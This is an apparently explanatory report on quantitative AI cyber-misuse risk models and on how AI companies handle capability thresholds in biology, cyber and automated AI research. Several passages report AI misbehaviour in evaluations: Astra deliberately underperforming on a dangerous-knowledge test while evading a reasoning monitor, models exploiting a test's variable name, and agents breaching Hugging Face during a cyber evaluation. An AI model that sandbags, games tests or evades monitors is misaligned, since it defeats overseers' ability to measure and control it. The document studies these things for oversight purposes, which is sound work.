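| Factor | Without AI | With an AI that solves a given task |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group each year | 20 | 25 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of running malware there | 25% | 40% |
| Chance of spreading and extorting money | 40% | 50% |
| Loss per successful attack | $500,000 | $500,000 |
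| Expected yearly loss | $10 million | $45 million |

The expected loss rises 4.5-fold, although no single factor rises by more than 60%, because the factors are multiplied together. Errors in the factors multiply too. If the right figure for running malware with AI is 30% instead of 40%, the expected loss falls by a quarter, to about $34 million. If all five of the estimates that changed are 20% too high, the expected loss should be about $18 million instead of $45 million. Independent errors would partly cancel out, but these may not be independent, because an expert who believes that success on test tasks carries over to real attacks will probably raise every estimate.

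In these models, errors in quantities can distort the risk estimate more than errors in probabilities. If a probability is estimated at 40%, the true value can be at most 2.5 times higher, but an estimate of the number of criminal groups could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

### The 2025 pilot

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried the central part of this method on a single step of a cyberattack. In that step, a crime group that has used targeted emails to get into the systems of an S&P 500 company has to create and install working malware. Forecasters in another study had estimated that the group would have a 25% chance of succeeding at this step without AI.

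The test tasks came from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 exercises from hacking competitions. Contestants typically have to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a deliberate flaw. The researchers measured difficulty by first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took, and chose five tasks with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours.

They invited twenty experts, and seven stayed for the whole two-hour online workshop. The researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question, which left five people in two groups. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read a description and make an estimate, five minutes to discuss it within their group, and two and a half to revise it. Averaging the final estimates in the paper's appendix gives:

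| First solve time of the hardest task the AI can solve | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 27.5% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

The paper puts the chance of success at 30–35% with the AI models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that solves all of Cybench. But for the hardest task, none of the five estimators gave a final estimate between 38% and 70%, so none of them held the view expressed by the overall average of 58%.

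Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI that could solve such difficult tasks would help them a lot. Group B thought the exercises were isolated puzzles, while real malware development involves many connected problems. Both groups had the same information about the AI but disagreed about construct validity, so more Cybench results wouldn't have resolved their disagreement. The paper concludes that building more exercises of this kind won't help, and recommends tests closer to the real harm, such as uplift studies.

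The discussions may have widened the split. On the last task, one member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to focus more on whether the challenge resembled a real network and less on whether it was hard. The five answers may be closer to two independent opinions than to five.

First solve time is also an imperfect guide to how useful an ability is to an attacker. Group A gave a lower estimate for the two-hour task than for the 42-minute one, and one member explained that the longer task was more tedious and needed less creativity.

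Replacing the 40% in the invented example with each group's average for the hardest task gives an expected loss of $43 million or $81 million. Only this step differs between the two estimates.

### Language models as simulated experts

A complete risk model needs many more estimates. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They added a second benchmark, BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws from programs that pay people to report them. For ransomware against small firms, each expert had to make up to 50 estimates, all with ranges, to cover ten factors and five tasks. Nine of the 43 experts approached agreed to take part. According to SaferAI's own summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the ransomware scenario alone cost $10,000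 and took eight weeks.

In the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced the experts. The researchers gave it five invented professional profiles and had it analyse each task, make an estimate and check for over- or under-confidence. One human expert reviewed the results for implausible values. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes this approach as cheap enough to use widely, fast enough to keep up with new threats, and easy to repeat and audit.

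The methodology paper reports four checks on the simulated experts. These experts could judge the difficulty of Cybench tasks from descriptions. Their risk estimates generally rose with task difficulty, and changed sensibly when the researchers made the attacker more capable or the defences stronger. The estimates also closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts.

The first three checks show that the estimates are fairly coherent, but coherent estimates can still be badly wrong. The fourth is weak because the human groups disagreed with each other. Murray and colleagues describe the simulated experts as consistent with the more conservative humans, presumably the group that expected little help from AI. None of the four checks compares an estimate with real attacks.

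In the full ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large with the human estimates as with the simulated ones. The simulated experts also sometimes gave lower estimates when the hardest task the AI could solve was more difficult, even though they were told it could solve all the easier tasks too.

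In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss. In the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, the loss fell. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall seems to come from the way they gave their ranges. For quantities, the risk models use a distribution with this mean:

mean = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

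Suppose the baseline for some quantity has a most likely value of 10 and a range from 1 to 100, which gives a mean of 23.5. If a simulated expert keeps the 10 but gives a range from 5 to 15, the mean drops to 10. The expected loss would then fall by more than half, even though the expert's most likely value hasn't changed. A surprising result from a risk model is therefore worth tracing back to the individual estimates before anyone looks for a real-world explanation. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

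### When AI solves the whole benchmark

SaferAI chose benchmarks that the best AI models were far from solving, because a risk model can't distinguish between two AI models that both get full marks. For its final simulations in October 2025, it used Claude Sonnet 4.5's Cybench score of 55% as the state of the art. Six months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported a score of 100% on the first attempt, on the 35 tasks that Anthropic could run. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 also scored 100%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89%. Contamination may have raised these scores, since the tasks come from public competitions.

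The mapping stops at the hardest task, so Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and all their more capable successors get the same estimate for every factor that depends on Cybench. The pilot's scale stops earlier, because four Cybench tasks have longer first solve times than the hardest one it used. In the full risk models, the factors that depend on BountyBench can keep rising until AI solves that benchmark too. This helps because the human experts' estimates of total risk were much more sensitive to BountyBench than to Cybench.

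Cybench no longer shows some large differences between models. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. Its lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was hard to see at first because both models scored close to the maximum on the benchmarks then available. Newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym made the gap visible. Anthropic reports both among its five cyber tests for the later Claude Opus 5, and no longer includes Cybench.

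For their top estimate, the experts also had to suppose that the AI could solve the benchmark's hardest task but would usually fail at anything harder. A perfect score doesn't establish the second part, because the benchmark can't show where an AI that has solved everything starts to fail. If greater ability never lowers the risk, and the experts correctly judged the weaker AI they considered, their top estimate is best treated as a minimum for an AI with a perfect score.

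Replacing the benchmark means asking the experts again, because their old answers were about the old tasks. Combining two benchmarks is even harder. If a factor depends on five levels of one benchmark and five of another, each expert has to make 25 estimates instead of five.

In the discussion under its summary, SaferAI says that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation of its approach. It is working on adding records of what AI models do during tests, trackers of real incidents, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising whole attacks. Ranges can also become too easy for AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's ranges.

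A critic in the same discussion would drop the mapping, show experts everything known about a new AI model and ask them to estimate the yearly damage. The critic doubts that Mythos Preview's benchmark scores are very informative about its impact. The critic also points out that the risk models don't capture how attacks might multiply once they become very profitable, or how defenders would respond to heavy losses. SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts asked a broad question may each imagine a different scenario.

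Both points seem right. SaferAI would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the broad ones to calibrate the step-by-step ones. Step-by-step estimates are also easier to revise, as with Righetti's model, because new evidence about malware changes only one step.

### Comparing the estimates with attacks in 2026

The risk models predict more harm as AI improves, and events in 2026 are consistent with that prediction. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reported in November that the year's count of software vulnerabilities had passed 100,000, more than double the 2025 total. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

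If the share of vulnerabilities that are exploited stays at 1.4% while the total doubles, the number exploited doubles too. But defenders also use AI to find flaws so that they can fix them, and a recorded flaw is easier to fix than an unknown one. The vulnerability count therefore measures activity by both attackers and defenders.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has more direct evidence. It reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The Centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. This is slightly at odds with the simulated experts' estimates, in which the number of attempts per attacker was never the biggest source of change.

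Neither finding confirms a particular estimate. Suppose one risk model predicts that losses will double and another predicts that they will rise tenfold. A marked rise in attacks is very likely under both, so observing such a rise gives little reason to favor either model. It is mainly evidence against the view that AI makes no difference.

The findings don't refute an estimate either, because they measure something else. SaferAI estimates yearly dollar losses from specific kinds of attack, assuming that defences stay the same and attackers have full access to the AI. But defences change. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, concludes that AI strengthens both attack and defence, and that the effect on systemic risk depends on access, computing power and economic incentives. A year with few losses could mean that the estimate was too high, or that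 safeguards and repairs worked.

It is also unclear which test score to compare with the attacks. According to the Centre, attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Mythos Preview's perfect score is the wrong input for attackers who used open models. AI abilities and attacks are also rising together, so it is hard to attribute a change in attacks to any one level of ability.

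A better test would use a prediction about a specific kind of attack. One of SaferAI's risk models predicts a substantial rise in double extortion, where criminals both encrypt a victim's data and steal it, once AI solves all of BountyBench. Murray and colleagues expect the rise to be large enough for companies that track attacks to notice. Even then, someone would have to check that criminals hadn't changed their methods for other reasons. The Cl0p ransomware group, once known for double extortion, now increasingly just steals the data, so many of its attacks would no longer count as double extortion.

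## Judge what a reached threshold means: biology and cyber

When a model passes the tests for a capability threshold, its developer can't leave open what the result means, because it has to decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards. AI companies have responded in five ways:

| Response | What an outsider can conclude | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Declare the threshold reached | The company thinks the model has the ability | OpenAI on Astra's cyber skills, September 2026 |
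| Apply safeguards because it can't rule the threshold out | The company couldn't show that the model lacks the ability | Anthropic on biology, May 2025 |
| Write harder tests | The old tests have stopped being informative | OpenAI's new biology tests, September 2026 |
| Rewrite the threshold | Nothing about the model | Anthropic on novel weapons, May 2026 |
| Replace fixed tests with an overall argument | Whatever the argument supports | Anthropic's Risk Reports, since February 2026 |

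If a risk estimate assumes that a model has a certain ability, rather than a certain test score, only a company's declaration that its model has reached the threshold comes close to meeting that condition, and the company is then judging its own product.

### Safeguards without a finding

In May 2025, Anthropic activated the set of required protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They are mainly aimed at attackers with modest resources and expertise who want chemical or biological weapons. They include classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

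Claude Opus 4 was the first model to get these safeguards, although Anthropic had not concluded that the model had crossed the threshold. In one of the company's trials, people drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic could no longer rule out a dangerous ability, but it didn't regard this result as proof of one.

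OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can operate a browser and other software for its user. In OpenAI's framework, a model is High in biology if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give. The company treated the agent as High, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence of such help.

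Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical capability level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan, according to the procedure quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*. In August 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for chemical and biological weapons because of the technical knowledge it showed in some scenarios. The company added safeguards and kept testing whether the model had reached the critical level.

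The argument for acting this early is that a missing filter could contribute to an epidemic, which is far worse than annoying biologists with an unnecessary one. Good evidence also takes a long time to collect, and a company that waited for a laboratory trial would have been selling the model for months by the time the results came in.

The main drawback is that a precaution can stay in place indefinitely without anyone finding out whether it was needed. Such a precaution also persuades few people outside the company. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it convince governments and competitors to act, but it concedes that its uncertainty leaves it with a "weak external case".

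A precautionary rating should therefore raise a risk estimate by less than a confirmed one. Suppose a forecaster puts the yearly risk at 1.5% if a model has the feared ability and 0.2% if it doesn't, and thinks a model with a precautionary rating has a 30% chance of having it. Their estimate should be 0.3 × 1.5% + 0.7 × 0.2%, or about 0.6%. (These numbers are invented, and leave out the effect of the safeguards that come with the rating.)

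### Harder biology tests

Fourteen months after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's biology rating was still a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of the skills a novice would need help with. Each has an indicative threshold, a score that suggests the model may have the ability in question. Astra passed three of the four, if refusals count as correct answers:

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
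|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The virology test uses the VCT's 322 questions, but OpenAI's threshold is much lower than the one in the 2025 expert forecast. It is roughly the score of an individual virologist at the 80th percentile, not the best team's score. o3 had already passed OpenAI's threshold in April 2025, so passing it doesn't distinguish Astra from a model 17 months older.

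The result on tacit knowledge depends on how OpenAI treats refusals. The test has 60 questions, so the two scores imply that Astra got 38 right and declined to fully answer 16. It needed 48 to pass. It got 38 of the other 44 right, or 86%, and at that rate it would have got about 14 of the 16, bringing its total to 52. Astra probably passes, unless the questions it declined are much harder than the rest.

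OpenAI is considering retiring this test and the one on unpublished protocols because they may be saturated. Astra passes one of the two tests that would remain and fails the other. The company says further laboratory trials could change its conclusion.

OpenAI has already changed its biology tests for the next threshold up, Critical, retiring two, keeping one and adding three. A model is Critical in biology if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a threat without human intervention. Astra fell short on all four current tests. It came closest on predicting which variants of a virus shell will assemble properly, where it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI also ran the three new tests on a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Its scores were about as low, so refusals don't explain Astra's results.

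New tests can make results informative again even if the threshold stays the same. The three that OpenAI added use unpublished experimental data, so a model can't have memorised the answers. They also replace tests that had known faults. In one retired test, the model had to identify which of five proteins binds to a target, without being told that only one did. Some interim versions of Astra inferred this from a variable name in the test software.

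But the company that writes a harder test also chooses the new passing score, knowing roughly how good its models are. OpenAI calls its new thresholds preliminary, says they were difficult to set, and expects to change them. It consulted 14 outside experts, which helps. Still, if a company replaces its tests whenever its models get close to passing, the models may never reach the threshold, however capable they become.

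A failed test is also less reassuring if the model can fail on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of them for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is evidence that Astra can hide its abilities when instructed to, but it doesn't show that Astra does so unprompted. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to hide its abilities.

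### From fixed tests to an overall argument

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its whole policy. The original, from 2023, consisted of if-then commitments that required certain safeguards once a model passed a certain level of ability. Anthropic writes that these levels turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, passing the quick tests no longer settled whether the risk was low or high, and a laboratory trial that the company had supported didn't settle it either.

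The new policy relies more on Risk Reports, which Anthropic plans to publish every three to six months. Each is meant to explain how the models' abilities, possible misuses and safeguards fit together, and to assess the overall risk. The policy gives little detail in advance about which tests will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

Other industries call a document like this a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, built to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that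 they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The change is smaller than it may seem, at least at OpenAI, because its April 2025 framework already treated test scores as indications and left the decision to the "holistic judgment" of an internal group of company leaders. That group's recommendations go to OpenAI's leadership for approval.

An overall argument can include evidence that a fixed score leaves out, such as how the model reached the score, what beginners achieve with it in a laboratory, and who has access to it. It can also account for conflicting test results, such as those from OpenAI's biology tests. Someone revising a risk estimate needs the same kinds of evidence, so a good Risk Report would help them more than a list of scores.

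An argument for releasing a model is much harder to fail than a test with a fixed threshold. Anyone can see that a model scored 55.8% against a threshold of 31%, but a company that wants to release a model can nearly always write a reasonable case for doing so. Someone outside the company therefore needs to review the argument critically. Anthropic's policy requires external review of Risk Reports in some circumstances, though the company said in February that its current models didn't yet require it. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its mission, the power to request these reviews and approve the reviewers.

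In version 3.3, from May 2026, Anthropic also revised the threshold itself for novel chemical and biological weapons, "to better track the threat model of concern". This can be a good reason, because a badly worded threshold may apply to harmless models or miss dangerous ones.

However, an estimate tied to a threshold's old wording doesn't automatically apply to the new wording. If a forecaster gave a probability of harm for models that cross the earlier threshold, someone has to check whether a given model would have crossed that one. Anthropic makes this easier by publishing a marked-up comparison with the previous version. A company could make it easier still by reporting, for a while, whether its models meet each version.

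### Astra's cyber rating

In cybersecurity, OpenAI went from uncertainty to a declaration in less than a month. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, said the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing.

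The announcement came after agents using a different OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that the model had reached the Critical threshold, the first model to do so. A model meets this threshold if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

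Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that Astra's training data had included material about the flaws being tested. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it took control using a different published flaw it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new version with 20 flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. On this version, Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and discovered two previously unknown flaws.

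The strongest evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas or directions. In 29 hours, it found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combined them into a working attack. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also started with an ordinary user account on a hardened operating system and gained full control of the system within 12 hours.

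OpenAI could make a declaration in cybersecurity but not in biology partly because dangerous abilities are easier to test directly in cybersecurity. Experts can let a model attack a real browser in a laboratory and see within days whether it succeeds. The equivalent in biology would be to let novices try to make a dangerous virus, so researchers use safer tasks and wait months for results.

The evidence that Astra had reached Critical was still mixed. The security company Irregular tested it on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target and that Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's own experts had given Astra its highest effort setting and up to 64 helper agents, which may partly explain why their results differed from Irregular's.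 One browser and one operating system aren't obviously "many" systems, so OpenAI seems to have interpreted its threshold cautiously. The rating is good evidence that Astra can break into some well-defended systems, but not that it can break into most.

Declaring that a model has reached the threshold, rather than repeating that the company "cannot rule out" that it has, commits the company to the strictest safeguards and gives governments and other developers a clear finding to act on. But a company that waits until it is sure may add the safeguards too late, and it has commercial reasons to delay an expensive rating. It may also have reasons to advertise one, since a model that can break into hardened systems appeals to customers who defend them. OpenAI avoided most of this delay by tightening its controls in August, before it had decided on the rating.

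The safeguards also affect what the rating implies about risk. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests for forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and other layers of protection are meant to catch what gets through. At launch, OpenAI limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. New monitoring checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. It requires about 20% more computing, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The cyber results in OpenAI's September 1 announcement came from a version with fewer restrictions than the public one, so they overstate what ordinary users could do without getting past the safeguards.

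### The promised halt and the rewritten framework

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* attributes the decision to models approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a document that mostly dates from 2023. OpenAI stressed that the new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach.

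The wording of the cyber threshold hardly changed between April 2025 and the rating, but OpenAI's description of how it would respond did:

| | Framework of April 2025 | Statements of August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who meets the cyber threshold | A "tool-augmented model" with either of the two abilities | A model with either of the same two abilities, "with the right tools and access" |
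| What follows | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards of a Critical standard | Stronger safeguards during development and before release, with pauses for work that doesn't meet them |
| When OpenAI updates the framework | Before any model reaches Critical | Rewrite announced two weeks before the rating |

The halt in the 2025 framework was to last only until OpenAI had specified the right safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, pointed out at the time that the company hadn't yet worked out what those would be. When the question became urgent, OpenAI worked them out in the same few weeks that it tested Astra. By the day of the rating, it considered them sufficient, so it no longer had a reason to halt. It released Astra two days later.

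OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and held back a large training run for future versions until August 28. It continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, though a reader of the 2025 framework might have expected "halt" to mean a fuller stop. OpenAI has published only a summary of its internal report on the safeguards, partly to avoid helping attackers. Outsiders therefore can't check whether it had settled on a standard before development went ahead.

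### Moved thresholds or poor tests

Critics of these policies accuse companies of moving a threshold when a model gets close to it. The companies reply that the tests were poor proxies for danger and that rules should improve as knowledge does. Each description fits some of the changes.

Some of Anthropic's record supports the critics. In 2024, it finished a round of evaluations three days later than its policy allowed, and the next version of the policy extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it amended the ASL-3 security standard to exclude threats from all sophisticated insiders. The earlier version had excluded only threats from highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and it may have been sensible, but it made the standard easier to meet just when the company had to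 meet it.

The replacement of ExploitBench supports the companies. OpenAI found a specific fault in it, built a new test without it, and published the results of both tests. The fault had made Astra look more capable than it was, so OpenAI could have used it as an excuse to avoid the Critical rating, but it gave the rating anyway. The retired biology test also had real faults, and Astra had scored 0% on it, so dropping it didn't hide a pass.

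Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 is harder to classify. The biology tests had become uninformative, as the laboratory trial of 2025 suggests. But Anthropic also gave two other reasons: a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements at the higher levels that one company could hardly meet alone. For the latter, it cited a RAND report that describes the strictest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Poor tests explain why a company would want better evidence, but not why it would drop a safeguard. Anthropic argues that the alternative was to define the higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply, and that it was more honest to openly separate its own plans from its advice to the industry. That is a fair point, but Anthropic has still promised less than before, because many of its public goals are now "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

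When a company changes a rule, the timing and direction of the change are therefore better evidence than the reason the company gives. The change deserves more trust if the company found the fault before its model passed the test or if the change adds to the company's duties, and less if it removes a duty that was about to apply. If the company publishes the result under both the old rule and the new one, outsiders can judge for themselves.

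### Legal duties when a threshold changes

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In the European Union, companies that have signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI must log how and why they changed their framework, and give the EU's AI Office the updated version within five business days. Both sets of rules largely let companies choose their own thresholds, and neither forbids raising one.

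Even the duty to explain may not cover the policies that people usually quote. Anthropic addresses these laws partly through a separate compliance framework, and OpenAI has one too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. A company could therefore change a threshold in its better-known policy, leave its compliance framework unchanged, and argue that the law doesn't require it to justify the change.

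## Judge a threshold whose definition changed: automated AI research at Anthropic

Anthropic added a threshold for automated AI research to its policy in October 2024 and had revised it four times by November 2026, when it declared the threshold met. Anthropic was concerned that AI could speed up AI development so much that nobody could assess the new risks in time. The versions of the threshold define this speedup differently, so a forecast or safeguard tied to an early version may not suit the version Anthropic says it has met.

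### Five versions

The table's wording for 2024 and 2025 comes from the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which summarises the older texts.

| Date | Operative words | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can "significantly advance AI development" | New threshold |
| March 2025 | AI that can "fully automate entry-level AI research work", or cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | Two levels |
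| February 2026 | "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Entry-level threshold dropped |
| April 2026 | "doubling the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities" | Doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough |
| July 2026 | The trend must seem "likely to lead to even greater acceleration" | Steady or slowing progress doesn't count |

Anthropic's two levels of March 2025 were far apart. An AI would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could do everything a junior researcher does. Such an AI might still barely change the overall pace of progress, since junior staff do only some of the work.

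Anthropic made the April change in response to readers who had noticed that "doubling" could refer either to progress or to researchers' productivity. On its website, the company called the change minor and said it didn't significantly alter the policy's substance. In the changelog, however, it also mentioned "some substantive changes" to make the threshold match what it had intended.

Under the July change, the threshold doesn't count cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. For example, suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools made up the difference. AI would have doubled the pace compared with a world without it, yet progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which better AI builds still better AI at a growing speed, and it admits it has found this hard to define.

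Under the July version, Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. For this, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

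### What a doubling requires

In the policy's example, a developer in a normal year might use three times as much computing power as the year before and find algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one. The gains multiply, so the result is 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

AI research assistants mostly improve the algorithms. If computing power still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one (3 × 3 × 3). Cotra (2026) similarly estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that algorithmic progress would have to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

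The researchers would have to speed up even more, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and computing for experiments matter equally, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast to make algorithmic progress two to three times as fast. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra's rough guess is that researchers would now have to work ten times as fast. Cotra accepts that this is very uncertain.

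In the same model, if researchers became twice as productive, algorithmic progress would be about 1.4 times as fast. In the policy's example, the yearly gain would rise from 9-fold to about 14-fold, so overall progress would be only about 20% faster. The April clarification therefore mattered a lot, because someone who read "doubling" as productivity would have considered the threshold met long before someone who read it as progress.

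How much a gain in researchers' productivity speeds up overall progress is contentious. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain the company had seen. If that gain was fourfold, researchers would have to work about 40 times as fast. The Redwood article argues that a 40-fold speed-up would do much more than double progress.

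In October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated the speed-up from their best internal model at about 12-fold. That is enough to double progress by Cotra's estimate, but less than a third of what is needed by Anthropic's earlier estimate. A survey of staff can't settle whether Anthropic has met the threshold while experts disagree this much about how such a speed-up translates into progress.

### From automated tests to staff surveys

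Anthropic at first relied mainly on automated tests of research and engineering tasks. In comments that wunan posted on the forum LessWrong, the researcher Hjalmar Wijk said that all of these were close to saturation by the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Anthropic also reported a survey of heavy users among its staff. Their median estimate was that the model doubled their output, and their mean estimate was that it more than tripled it. Wijk suspected that these figures were inflated, but saw very little evidence in the system card to rule out a dramatic acceleration soon.

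In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the entry-level threshold. However, it wrote that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to describe the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals, and how it had addressed them. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

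Two weeks later, the rewritten policy replaced the threshold. Anthropic's first Risk Report, also from February, put the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field at "very low". METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. Much of its criticism concerned the staff survey, which it said had too small a sample, overly coarse answer options and poorly framed questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

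METR's other main objection was that the argument considered only full automation. AI could greatly speed up research, and so increase the danger, before it could completely replace anyone. This is a problem of definition as much as evidence, because the survey didn't ask about the acceleration that the threshold describes.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of evidence from after the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own tests indicated that the model couldn't do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them. A risk judgment can be right even if the published argument for it is weak, but outsiders then need another reason to believe it.

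METR's own survey (2026) shows how much the wording of the questions matters. Respondents estimated that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but their median estimate for speed was threefold. METR expects answers about speed to overstate the change in value. People may speed up tasks that aren't worth doing, and a company's progress may depend on other tasks that haven't become faster.

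Anthropic also had to work out how much of its progress came from AI. After Claude Mythos Preview improved on earlier models by much more than usual, the company interviewed the researchers responsible and attributed the gains it could identify to human work. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's admission that this was its most direct evidence but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly".

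### The dispute over "less than a factor of 2"

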